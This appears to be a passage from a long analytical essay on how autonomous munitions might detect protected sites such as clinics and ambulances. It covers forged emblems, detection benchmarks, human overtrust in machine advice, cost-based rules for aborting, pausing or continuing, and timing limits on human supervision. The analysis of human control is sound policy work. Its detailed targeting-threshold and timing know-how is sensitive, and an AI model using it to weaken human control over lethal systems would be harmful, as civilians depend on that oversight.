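Because wounded soldiers and mobile medics cannot carry a radar beacon, the proposal would have manufacturers tag every hand-held weapon, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. An advantage is that armed people, rather than civilians, would have to make themselves identifiable. But every manufacturer and army would have to take part, and few armies would want their rifles to respond to an enemy's radio query.

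Transmitted signals work best for institutions with money, electricity and official authorisation. Doctors who set up a clinic in a house last month may have none of these, and even a well-equipped hospital can lose power during an attack. A missing signal is therefore no better evidence that a building is unprotected than a missing emblem on its roof.

### False emblems and forged signals

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I bans improper use of the red cross and similar emblems, and Article 37 bans perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to have protected status. Using the emblem perfidiously is a war crime if it causes death or serious injury.

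Hinck and colleagues argue that a signal that automatically halts weapons would be more valuable to abusers than a red cross, because a person who sees a red cross can often tell whether the place is really protected. Misuse would also be harder to expose, since the army operating a drone may never learn that the drone turned away. As a remedy, they propose a digital certificate that a neutral authority, such as the ICRC, could revoke.

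A certificate can prove who issued an emblem, but not what is happening inside the building. A failed check also proves little, since a clinic in a besieged town may have been unable to renew its certificate. Designers should therefore not let software treat an invalid signature as a sign of a military target. Just Security notes that an enemy's misuse of emblems in general does not end the attacker's legal duty to protect civilians. If a weapon records every signal that stopped it, people can investigate suspected abuse afterwards without making the weapon less responsive to genuine emblems.

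### Recognising that something is unfamiliar

An ordinary classifier assigns every object to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose it is trained to recognise air-defence vehicles, trucks and buses, and its camera picks up a mobile X-ray unit. Its scores for those three categories have to add up to 100 percent, so it might return "truck, 92 percent" for a vehicle unlike anything in its training data.

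Open-set recognition gives a classifier a "none of these" option. A common method is to set a threshold, for example 90 percent, and label an object as unknown if its highest score falls below it. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that this assumes unknown objects will score low. The X-ray unit did not score low. Other methods measure how far an object lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

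Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) separates near cases, which resemble the known classes, from far cases, which differ greatly in content. The dangerous confusions in targeting are mostly near cases, such as an ambulance built on a military truck chassis, and near cases are usually harder to detect.

#### Results on ordinary photographs

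*TriScore* (2026) compares recent methods for telling known images from unknown ones, using small, everyday images. To compare the methods fairly, researchers set each one's threshold so that it classifies 95 percent of one group correctly, either the known or the unknown images, and then measure how much of the other group it misclassifies. Three of the strongest methods misclassified an average of between 48 and 50 percent of the other group.

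An error rate like that would mean either that a system set to accept 95 percent of familiar objects also accepts about half of the unknown ones, or that a system set to flag 95 percent of unknown objects also flags about half of the familiar ones. Results also vary widely around the averages. One simple method got 12 percent wrong on handwritten digits and 70 percent on a set of colour photographs.

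#### Results on aerial images

Detection from the air is harder, because the software first has to find the object. In *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the labels for some categories, such as storage tanks and vehicles, and tested whether a detector would still flag those objects as unknown. Their method first estimates whether a patch of the image contains an object, and then how uncertain the network is about the object's type. In the five main tests, it found 37 to 59 percent of the unknown objects, and it beat the best earlier method in four.

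Software can fail on an unknown object by overlooking it or by mistaking it for something known. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark, counts these failures separately. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, the detector found 55 percent of the unknown objects and mistook only two for a known type, so it overlooked nearly all the rest. Overlooking an object is the more worrying failure for the clinic, because making the classifier more cautious does not help if the software has treated the object as background and never tried to classify it.

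#### Results on radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected as the platform moves, so it works at night and through cloud. It does not show the colour of a painted emblem. Neural networks score about 99 percent on MSTAR, the standard set of radar images of military vehicles, but *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) warns that high scores under MSTAR's ideal conditions do not show that the recognition problem is solved.

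*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. Networks could achieve a large part of them with the vehicle removed from the image, by relying on the ground around it. In another experiment, the training data showed some vehicle types only from angles other than the one tested. When the test angle was 45 degrees away from the views the network had of those types, it misidentified 89.5 percent of those vehicles as types it had seen from the test angle. Random guessing would have done so 75 percent of the time.

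The experiment shows that a gap in the data can produce a confident wrong name instead of "unknown". It does not measure the response to a completely new type, because the network had been trained on these vehicles from other angles. The network recognised the other types well from the same angle, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

#### Why unfamiliar does not mean protected

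Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar things would miss a family car, or the clinic if it is in an ordinary house, because both look like things that are common in the training data. But it would flag an air-defence vehicle with new armour, even though that is a lawful target. This method is most useful for catching mistakes about the target itself, such as the X-ray unit that scored as a truck.

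A cruder check of the target's surroundings may protect more people, because recognising a building or a person is much easier than recognising a clinic. A munition that flags any building near its target would flag a clinic without having to identify it as one. This would be consistent with the legal presumption that houses and schools are civilian, but in a town the munition would raise a flag almost everywhere.

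### Which errors end in harm

Often a person is watching as well. Devitt and colleagues list the eight possible combinations of what is really there, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. They assume that either the operator or the machine can prevent the strike. The last two columns below show the results under different arrangements.

| Reality | Operator perceives | Machine perceives | Either can stop the strike | Nobody is watching | Operator has the final word |
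|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Spared | **Harmed** | Spared |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Spared | Spared | **Harmed** |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | **Harmed** | **Harmed** | **Harmed** |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | Needless stop | Needless stop | Needless stop |
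| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Needless stop | Strike | Needless stop |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Needless stop | Needless stop | Strike |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Strike | Strike | Strike |

When either the machine or the operator can stop a strike, the strike harms a protected entity only if both fail to recognize that it is protected. But the attacker gives up a lawful target if either one mistakes it for a protected entity. If jamming cuts the link, the machine's failure to recognize a protected entity is enough to cause harm. If the operator can overrule the machine, the operator's failure is enough. Giving the operator the final word also allows some lawful strikes that the machine would have wrongly stopped, so the choice of how to respond to a flag is a trade-off between sparing protected entities and striking lawful targets.

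The number of rows does not indicate how often each occurs. If the operator missed 10 percent of protected entities and the machine missed 5 percent, and their errors were unrelated, only 0.5 percent would be missed by both. But their errors are likely to be related. Both may depend on the same camera, so a cloud that hides a red crescent from the software would also hide it from the operator. An operator who has come to rely on the machine may also stop looking.

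### How often a flag is real

If protected entities are rare among the things a platform encounters, even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose 100 of 100,000 encounters involve a protected entity. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity catches 95 of them and misses 5. If its false-alarm rate is 2 percent, it also flags 1,998 of the other 99,900 encounters. Of its 2,093 flags, 95 are correct, or about one in 22.

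These figures are illustrative. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time changes.

| Situation, per 100,000 encounters | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| An emblem detector, when only 20 of the 100 carry an emblem | 19 | 81 | 1,998 | 1 in 106 |
| A false-alarm rate of 50 percent | 95 | 5 | 49,950 | 1 in 527 |
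| A second, independent check of the same quality has to agree | 90 | 10 | 40 | 7 in 10 |
| A town where 10,000 encounters involve a protected entity | 9,500 | 500 | 1,800 | 5 in 6 |

The emblem row shows why a high test score can mislead. The detector still finds 95 percent of the emblems, but it misses four fifths of the protected entities because they have no emblem. A second check removes nearly all the false alarms but doubles the number of misses. False alarms fall this much only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which would not be the case for two programs analysing the same blurred picture.

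When only one flag in 22 is real, an operator learns that a flag is usually a painted shed. Dismissing every flag at a glance would be correct about 95 percent of the time, so the habit would feel justified. But if the operator wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real flags, the platform would strike in 19 more encounters with protected entities, in addition to the 5 the detector missed. The false alarms would then have led to more harm than the detector's misses. The reportedly ignored warnings before Minab may be an example.

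If every flag stopped an attack, commanders would give up 1,998 lawful strikes to avoid 95 unlawful or doubtful ones, and some would want the detector switched off. But many of those false alarms might come from the same few objects. If a person checks the painted shed once and records the result, the system need not flag it every time a platform passes, provided the record expires before someone could turn the shed into a clinic.

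Operators may also trust the flags too much. Only 5 of the 97,907 encounters without a flag involve a protected entity, so an operator could reasonably conclude that an unflagged encounter involves nothing protected. But those 5 are unlikely to be a random sample. They will tend to be unmarked clinics and people under trees, whose only remaining protection was a careful look by a human.

How much an operator should trust a flag also depends on the place. In the town, five flags in six are real, even with the same detector and settings. An operator who learned to dismiss flags over empty countryside would usually be wrong to dismiss them in the town.

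## Choosing between aborting, pausing and continuing

Once the munition has flagged the building by the yard, it must abort, pause or continue. Someone has to choose a default before launch for cases where no more specific instruction applies. Each option has serious defenders, though few people would want the same default for every weapon in every place.

### The case for aborting

The argument for aborting compares the two mistakes the munition could make.

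1. If it strikes the clinic, nobody can undo the harm.
2. If it needlessly spares the vehicle, the army can usually find the vehicle again and attack it later.
3. When a weapon might make either mistake and only one of them is permanent, it should risk the other.

Few people dispute the first premise, but the second is false for some targets. If the weapon aborts when friendly bombers are ten minutes away, the vehicle may shoot one down, and nobody can undo that either. Defenders of aborting can reply that commanders usually know beforehand when a target is urgent and can load a different instruction for that mission. The second premise holds very well for buildings, such as the school at Minab.

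If the third premise covers any risk at all, it would require aborting every attack, because there is always some chance that a building near a target shelters civilians. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. The sensible reply is to abort only above a certain level of risk, but this complicates the argument because someone has to specify that level.

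#### Enemies who shelter among civilians

Another objection is that if a weapon reliably turns away from hospitals, an enemy has more reason to put its vehicles beside them, which could leave patients in greater danger than before. The worry is realistic. Schmitt and Schauss note that weaker armed groups intentionally fight close to civilians, which makes it harder for attackers to verify targets and assess proportionality.

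However, any attacker who obeys the law already gives the enemy a reason to use civilians as shields, because the law forbids strikes that would cause excessive civilian harm. An automatic abort adds to this incentive only when it stops strikes that a careful person would have approved. Additional Protocol I also forbids using civilians as shields, but an attacker whose enemy does so must still take every feasible precaution to protect them.

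An abort ends only one munition's attack. A person can then examine the site and order another attack if that would be lawful, so the vehicle does not become immune. The enemy still gains a delay, which may be all it needs. There appears to be no public evidence of how much automatic restraint changes where armies put their equipment, so nobody can say how large this drawback is. It is still a reason to pause rather than abort when the link works, because a person who finds the strike lawful can then approve it within minutes.

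### The case for pausing

The case for pausing is that the lawfulness of a strike depends on context, people are better than software at judging context, and asking a person has few drawbacks.

To support the point about context, the ICRC says the legal definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for "context-specific and values-based assessments". Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that in a war between regular armies, telling a tank or a fighter jet from a civilian object is usually a simple matter of object recognition. This is a fair point about the air-defence vehicle, but it does not extend to the clinic. Wood also accepts that attackers must still minimise the risk to civilians nearby.

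The evidence that people do better than software is mixed. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, the attackers had deliberately accepted the harm, but in the vast majority, people had mistakenly overlooked signs that civilians were present or taken civilians for fighters. The analysis covers only attacks that harmed civilians, so it cannot show how often people make these errors or whether software would have made fewer.

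Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine agrees or disagrees with them. In the first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators in a simulation. Eight aerial images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire.

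Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, close to chance. The task tested memory for briefly shown symbols, so it is weak evidence of how well a trained operator would recognise a clinic, but better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the robot's, which is a common remedy for this deference. A designer could go further and treat an answer of "protected" from either the operator or the machine as a reason not to strike.

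People do not describe themselves as so easily swayed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly. The study collected moral judgments and written comments on them, so it does not contradict Holbrook and colleagues. But it is a reason to measure how operators behave rather than rely on what they report.

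A person's ability to gather more information is a better reason to ask them than their eyesight. An operator who is no better than the software at interpreting a blurred image may still find out what the building is by telephoning the hospital, comparing the picture with a public map or requesting a view from another aircraft.

Asking is cheap only while there is a link and time to use it, so pausing always needs a second default behind it.

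### The case for continuing

Defenders of continuing point out that the commander has already made a judgment by choosing the type of target, the area, the time and the weapon. They argue that a flag from the munition usually adds little, because most flags may be false, and that breaking off can lead to deaths elsewhere, among bomber crews or among civilians whom the targeted vehicle's side is attacking. They conclude that the munition should carry out its orders unless a person changes them.

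According to Wood, the law judges how people use a weapon in particular circumstances, and it permits some attacks that the attacker expects to harm civilians. An autonomous weapon might be the most discriminating one available for an urgent target. Wood's example of extreme military advantage is the bridge over the Rhine at Remagen, which the Allies needed intact for their advance into Germany.

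In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Michael Schmitt also defends acting under some doubt. He quotes Krass, the Department of Defense's general counsel, as saying that the law does not prevent commanders from making timely decisions based on good-faith assessments of the available information.

A commander who did not know about the clinic can sometimes still have judged the risk to places like it. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Its commander could launch it only at night, when buses are empty and parked, and keep it at least 500 feet from every known school. The commander would then have judged the risk to buses, even though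 nobody had identified a particular bus.

This answer works for dangers the commander foresaw and limited, but not for a clinic that nobody foresaw and the munition has now detected, because approving an attack in advance does not fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend it. Krass's emphasis on available information can even support protecting the clinic. If the munition is transmitting pictures of the queue, they are part of the information available.

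The point about lives elsewhere is harder to dismiss, but it depends on facts that the commander knows and the munition cannot detect. For the software to take those facts into account, someone has to load them before launch or send them during the flight, in a form it can use. One such form is a number for how much harm breaking off the attack would cause.

### A rule from the theory of abstention

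Engineers have studied a simpler version of this choice for more than fifty years. When a classifier is unsure, it can give its best guess or decline to answer, which they call abstention or rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for declining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining. At 80 percent confidence, the expected penalty for answering is also 0.2, so the classifier should answer only when its confidence is higher. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figures and points out that the classifier only needs to know whether its confidence is above 80 percent, not whether it is 88 or 96 percent.

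A weapon needs two additions. Its mistakes have very unequal costs, and when it declines, a person who can also be wrong takes over. Research on "learning to defer", which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to work by Madras and colleagues, handles the second addition by putting the human expert's decisions into the cost function. The rule then has five quantities:

- p is the probability that the object is protected;
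- H is the cost of striking it if it is protected;
- M is the cost of a false abort;
- c is the cost of asking a person, including the delay;
- e is the human error rate, meaning the chance that the person gives the wrong answer.

The expected cost of each response is:

| Response | Expected cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | pH | The strike does harm only if the object is protected |
| Abort | (1 − p)M | Aborting is a mistake only if the object is not protected |
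| Pause and ask | c + e[pH + (1 − p)M] | Asking always costs c, and a wrong answer leads to one of the two mistakes |

The munition should choose whichever response costs least.

The values H = 1000, M = 10, c = 1 and e = 0.05 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They make striking a protected object 100 times as bad as a false abort, and the operator wrong one time in twenty. The expected loss is then 1000p for continuing, 1.5 + 49.5p for asking and 10 − 10p for aborting. To keep the loss lowest, the munition should continue when p is below about 0.16 percent, ask when p is between that and about 14.3 percent, and abort when p is higher.

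| Probability that the object is protected | Cost of continuing | Cost of asking | Cost of aborting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | Continue |
| 5% | 50 | 4.0 | 9.5 | Ask |
| 50% | 500 | 26.3 | 5.0 | Abort |

With no link, the munition cannot ask its operator. Continuing and aborting have the same expected loss at a probability of about 0.99 percent, so the munition should abort above that. Jamming therefore makes it strike in some cases where it would otherwise have asked, and abort in many more.

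The formula fits the case of an ambulance that the munition may have misidentified as a truck. In the clinic case, aborting means the army loses a real target whether or not the building is protected, so the loss from aborting is M rather than (1 − p)M. With the same values, this raises the upper threshold only from 14.3 to 14.4 percent, and the threshold without a link from 0.99 to 1 percent.

#### What the rule implies in the countryside and in a town

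In the earlier example, about one in 22 of the detector's flags over the countryside was real. After a flag, p is therefore about 4.5 percent, and the munition should ask its operator, or abort if it has no link. Without a flag, p is about 0.005 percent, so the munition should continue.

In a town where one encounter in ten involves something protected, a flag raises p to 84 percent, and the munition should abort. Without a flag, p is about 0.56 percent, which is above the threshold for asking, so the munition would have to ask before every strike. With no link, the rule would let it continue, and on average about one unflagged strike in 177 would hit something protected. If that is unacceptable, either H is higher than 1000 or such a munition should not be over the town without a link.

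A commander can lower p without improving the software, as Trumbull's example shows. If the area contains one school bus per ten armoured vehicles, about one match in 100 is a bus, which is just over the threshold for aborting without a link. If restrictions on time and place cut the ratio to one bus per 1,000 armoured vehicles, only about one match in 10,000 is a bus.

#### What moves the thresholds

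Each row below changes one value in the original example.

| Change | Continue below | Abort above | Abort above, with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 14.3% | 0.99% |
| H = 100 | 1.6% | 58.6% | 9.1% |
| H = 10,000 | 0.016% | 1.7% | 0.10% |
| M = 100 | 0.63% | 64.8% | 9.1% |
| e = 0.28 | 0.53% | 2.2% | 0.99% |
| e = 0.46 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Between the first two thresholds, the munition queries its operator. If H is ten times as large, all the thresholds fall to roughly a tenth, so a designer who thinks that H could be anywhere between 1000 and 10,000 can set them only to within a factor of about ten.

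The last two rows use error rates close to those that Holbrook and colleagues measured before the robot spoke and after it disagreed. At 28 percent, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks to a small fraction of its original size. At 46 percent there is no such range, because asking loses more than the answer gains. With these costs, the range disappears once e reaches about 45 percent. A laboratory memory task cannot establish a real operator's error rate, but the calculation shows why anyone who relies on pausing needs to measure it.

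The single error rate also obscures a common failure, in which the operator approves every strike. Such an operator is wrong about every protected object but makes no errors on other targets. Asking that operator gives an expected loss of c + pH, which is always worse than continuing without asking, and the strike then appears to have human approval. To detect this failure, a designer should replace e with two rates, one for strikes wrongly approved and one for strikes wrongly refused.

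#### Whether the probability is right

The rule depends on accurate estimates of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. For a weapon, this could mean a lower threshold for objects that look like ambulances than for objects that look like tanks.

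*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining to answer: ambiguity, when the object lies in a region where the classifier cannot separate the classes reliably, and novelty, when the object differs too much from anything in the training data. The rule handles ambiguity fairly well, but novelty makes p itself unreliable. The X-ray unit that scored "truck, 92 percent" would get a low p for being protected, and the munition would continue because of a meaningless number. A sign that an object is unfamiliar should therefore lead directly to a pause or an abort, however low p appears.

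The nearest working example is a gate for household robots, described in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), that uses a table of penalties to decide whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 or 2 for asking, depending on whether the instruction was clear or unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear is above 94.7 percent, refuse it when that probability is below 40 percent, and ask in between. In household tests, the average penalty per decision was 0.28 with the gate and 0.57 to 0.83 for systems without it, and the gate let through none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

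Derner also tested gates that estimated confidence only by asking the language model ten times and counting the answers, which were often unanimous. This estimate was so coarse that in two of the six model configurations tested, such a gate never executed a clear instruction. A weapon needs much finer estimates than a household robot, since its lower threshold is 0.16 percent. At that level only about one object in 630 is protected, so a tester needs several hundred examples just to tell 0.16 percent from 1 percent.

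### Whether numbers can settle it

The ICRC holds that judgments about who and what is a lawful target "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Schmitt and Schauss write several formulae to show how the factors in a decision depend on one another, but they warn against reading them as "mechanical deterministic calculations" and leave it to a reasonable commander to judge when there is enough certainty.

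The ICRC objects in part that any estimate of p may be baseless, because people in war behave in endlessly varied ways and their protection can depend on intentions that no sensor detects. An advocate of the rule can accept this for people and unfamiliar objects, and have the weapon pause or abort in those cases without calculating anything. The estimate is easier to defend for military vehicles in a well-surveyed area, which is also where the ICRC would permit autonomous weapons.

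The rest of the objection is that H and M can't be compared, because forty patients and one air-defence vehicle have no common unit. But any fixed threshold implies an exchange rate between them. A designer who makes a munition abort above a 1 percent risk has treated a strike on a protected object as 99 times as bad as a false abort, whether or not anyone wrote the figure down. Writing it down lets lawyers and commanders dispute it. The ICRC could answer that this is a good reason to keep such munitions away from places where they would have to make the trade, and the arithmetic doesn't refute that.

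#### Putting the law before the calculation

A worse defect is that the arithmetic can permit unlawful attacks. Suppose the target is so valuable that a commander sets M at 100,000 and leaves H at 1000. With no link, the munition would continue unless the object was more than 99 percent likely to be protected, so it would attack something that was 98 percent likely to be an ambulance. The law forbids this however valuable the intended target would have been, so no value of M can justify it.

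The remedy is to apply the law as a constraint before comparing any costs:

1. If the object the munition is about to strike shows clear signs of protection, or the doubt exceeds a limit that people set before launch, continuing is not an option.
2. If something protected is near the target, continuing is an option only if a person has judged that the expected harm would be proportionate, either now or in a pre-launch assessment that covers this situation.
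3. The munition then compares the costs of whatever options remain.

The calculation can now make the weapon more cautious than the legal limit requires, but never less cautious. If the limit were 5 percent, the original example without a link would still abort above 0.99 percent. With M = 100, the calculation alone would allow strikes up to 9.1 percent, but the constraint would stop any above 5 percent.

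This answers the objection that the rule would trade a known hospital for military advantage, but three difficulties remain. Someone still has to turn "doubt" into a limit that software can apply, and the law gives no figure. For the clinic beside a lawful target, the constraint is proportionality, which itself requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. The constraint also applies to each strike separately, so a thousand strikes with a 0.9 percent risk each would hit about nine protected objects on average, even if every strike met the constraint.

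Philosophers have a similar dispute about duties under uncertainty. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good, and many have avoided decision theory because it resembles the weighing of consequences that they reject. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the basic principles of decision theory should not put them off. He argues elsewhere that the wrongness of a killing depends partly on the probability that the victim is not liable to be killed. If he is right, a higher p makes a strike morally worse in itself, and H should reflect the wrong done to the victims as well as their number. That would justify a large H but would not determine its value.

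### A table of responses

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They propose a strict default, under which a person selects every target, with exceptions set by "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against incoming missiles could engage on their own while a person supervises with a veto. Loitering and learned decision-making would be reasons for more human control. They consider meaningful control incompatible with a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

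The table below combines the legal constraint with the cost rule in the same form. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the row that lets a munition continue without a link. "Enough time" means enough for a person to receive the picture, look at it and reply.

| Type of entity | Degree of doubt | Time left | Link | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself may be protected | Clear signs of protection | Any | Any | Abort |
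| The target itself may be protected | Some doubt | Enough | Working | Pause |
| The target itself may be protected | Some doubt | Too little, or no link | Any | Abort |
| Protected neighbour of a lawful target | Clear or likely | Enough | Working | Pause for a person to assess proportionality |
| Protected neighbour of a lawful target | Clear or likely | Too little, or no link | Any | Abort, unless a person's pre-launch assessment covers this situation |
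| Unfamiliar object or building | Probability unreliable | Enough | Working | Pause |
| Unfamiliar object or building | Probability unreliable | Too little, or no link | Any | Abort |
| Nothing protected detected, in a populated area | Low, but above the threshold for asking | Enough | Working | Pause |
| Nothing protected detected, in a populated area | Low, but above the threshold for asking | Too little, or no link | Any | Abort |
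| Nothing protected detected, in an empty and recently surveyed area | Below the threshold for asking | Any | Any | Continue |
| Protected neighbour of an incoming weapon that threatens people | Any | Seconds | Operator supervising | Continue within limits approved beforehand, unless the operator vetoes |

Because of the strike in 177, the table is stricter than the cost rule in populated areas. The cost rule would have let the munition continue over the town without a link.

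#### An ambulance beside a missile launcher

The launcher is a lawful target, and the ambulance is a protected neighbour. If the munition has a communications link, it pauses. A person may then discover that the ambulance crew is loading a patient and will be gone in three minutes, or that the launcher is about to fire.

Without a link, the munition aborts, and the launcher may then fire a missile that kills more people than were in the ambulance. This is the strongest argument for continuing, and a person who knew all the facts might lawfully strike. But the munition cannot tell how many people are in the ambulance or where the missile would land, and a proportionality assessment has to compare the two. If commanders expect launchers to stand near ambulances, they can assess that situation before launch and approve a narrow exception, or send a weapon that lets someone watch. If they did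 neither, aborting at least prevents their omission from leading to a strike on medics.

#### A school that looks disused

Suppose a target profile matches equipment that appears to be stored inside a school. The windows are broken, the yard is overgrown and nobody is in sight.

These signs hardly lower the probability that the school is protected. A closed school is still a civilian object, and it becomes a lawful target only if its actual or intended military use makes it one. In case of doubt, the presumption for buildings normally dedicated to civilian purposes applies. The broken windows do affect H, because they suggest that fewer people would die.

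Even that reduction may be small. Schools look empty at night and during holidays, but displaced families sometimes shelter in them. If the building has a 90 percent chance of being empty (H = 100) and a 10 percent chance of sheltering families (H = 5000), the expected H is 590. That raises the threshold for aborting without a link from about 1 percent to only about 1.7 percent, and the doubt about this building is far greater. The school will not move, so little is lost by waiting. The munition should pause if it has a link and abort if it does not.

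#### An incoming missile and an airliner

A ship's defensive system might detect a missile that will hit in twenty seconds, while an airliner is crossing the area behind the missile. If the system is unsure which of the two radar tracks is the missile, it must not fire at a track that may be the protected airliner. Human supervision does not guarantee that a target is identified correctly. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

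If the missile's track is clear and the danger is that the interceptor or its debris will hit the airliner, the airliner is a neighbour. Aborting is then no longer the safe choice, because people may die either way. Suppose the missile has a 50 percent chance of killing 40 sailors, and 150 people are aboard the airliner. Not firing would lead to 20 deaths on average, so firing would lead to fewer deaths if the risk of destroying the airliner is below about 13 percent. But sailors and passengers do not count equally in law, because passengers are civilians, while a sailor's life counts as part of the military advantage. If each passenger counted ten times as much as a sailor, the limit would fall to about 1.3 percent.

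Twenty seconds is too short for that debate, so officers have to set the limit beforehand, and the supervising operator needs a veto for situations they failed to foresee. The system should also wait a few seconds if that would let the airliner clear the area and still leave time to intercept. If the missile were heading for empty sea, the system should let it fall, because intercepting it would bring almost no advantage to justify even a small risk to the passengers.

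## Carrying out a pause or an abort

Software can select "pause" in a few milliseconds, but the munition keeps flying towards the vehicle until it changes course. A pause spares the clinic only if a person answers while the munition can still turn away, and an abort does so only if the munition comes down somewhere less harmful.

### What the operator needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three conditions for supervising an autonomous system. The operator must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a permanent communications link. A pause also requires an operator with the authority to answer the weapon, and a fixed response for the weapon to follow if no answer comes.

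Time and a working link help little if the operator misunderstands the scene. In February 2010, an American drone crew in the Afghan province of Uruzgan watched a small group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present, but the troops who had to decide whether to attack never learned this, and helicopters fired on the vehicles. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, puts the civilian casualties at 23.

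An alert about the clinic should therefore go straight to the person who decides, and show the crescent and the queue as well as the vehicle. If it showed only the vehicle, the operator would check only the vehicle, which is not in doubt.

Only someone able to assess proportionality should approve the strike, but anyone watching should be able to stop it. At Kunduz, the officer who took MSF's phone call had no quick way to stop the attack.

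### A munition with sixty seconds

Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second and detects the clinic from 3 kilometres away. If it keeps flying straight, it will reach the clinic in 60 seconds. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture travels to the operator and the answer travels back | 2 | 2 | 2,900 m |
| Operator works out what the picture shows | 20 | 22 | 1,900 m |
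| Operator decides | 15 | 37 | 1,150 m |
| Munition turns away | 5 | 42 | 900 m |

That leaves 18 seconds to spare. But if the operator has just started on an alert from another munition, this alert has to wait 35 seconds. The total rises to 77 seconds, and the answer arrives 12 seconds after the munition hits the vehicle.

Such collisions would be common even with a moderate workload. Suppose one operator supervises ten munitions, each of which raises an alert every 20 minutes on average. Alerts then arrive about every two minutes. If they come at random and the operator takes them in order, about 18 percent would wait longer than 18 seconds and be answered too late, even though the operator would be idle about 70 percent of the time.

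Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the first also takes time. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated defence against drones in which radar and a radio-frequency sensor had to agree before a person could authorise a response. Gathering that evidence took 12.2 seconds on average, before any human deliberation. Computing took almost none of that time. An acoustic sensor detected the drone first, and the system then had to wait for it to fly into radar range. A similar delay would use up two thirds of the munition's spare time.

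Better sensors would help, because the sequence needs at least 2,100 metres of warning for one alert and 3,850 metres for two, but it is simpler for the munition to start circling as soon as it raises the alert. Fuel, rather than distance to the target, then limits how long the operator has to decide. The camera may lose sight of the vehicle during circling, and the munition may pass over other houses, but a munition that keeps flying towards the target while the operator decides is hardly pausing.

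### A missile with eight seconds

A missile travelling at 240 metres per second that detects the clinic from 2 kilometres away has about 8 seconds before reaching it. To complete the same 42-second sequence, it would have to detect the clinic from about 10 kilometres away. If turning away takes 5 seconds, about 3 seconds remain for a decision, so only an onboard response is possible. In practice, a pause would therefore result in whatever action the missile is set to take when no answer arrives.

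The onboard response also has to be fast every time. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models controlling drones took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per step, depending on the model, with no upper limit on how long a step could take. The paper concludes that emergency stops should run on separate, deterministic mechanisms, which always respond the same way to the same input. Its fixed checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but they could only refuse a command, and stopping the aircraft took longer. A human safety pilot also had a radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot.

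The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert, and enough time to intervene, before an attack begins. A slow munition can circle to give the operator that time. For the missile, a person has to check the target before launch, for instance by using another aircraft to take a fresh look at it.

### When no answer comes

A munition may get no reply from its operator because the link is jammed, a hill blocks the signal, the operator is busy, or the reply was lost. It often cannot distinguish these cases, so its default has to be acceptable in all of them.

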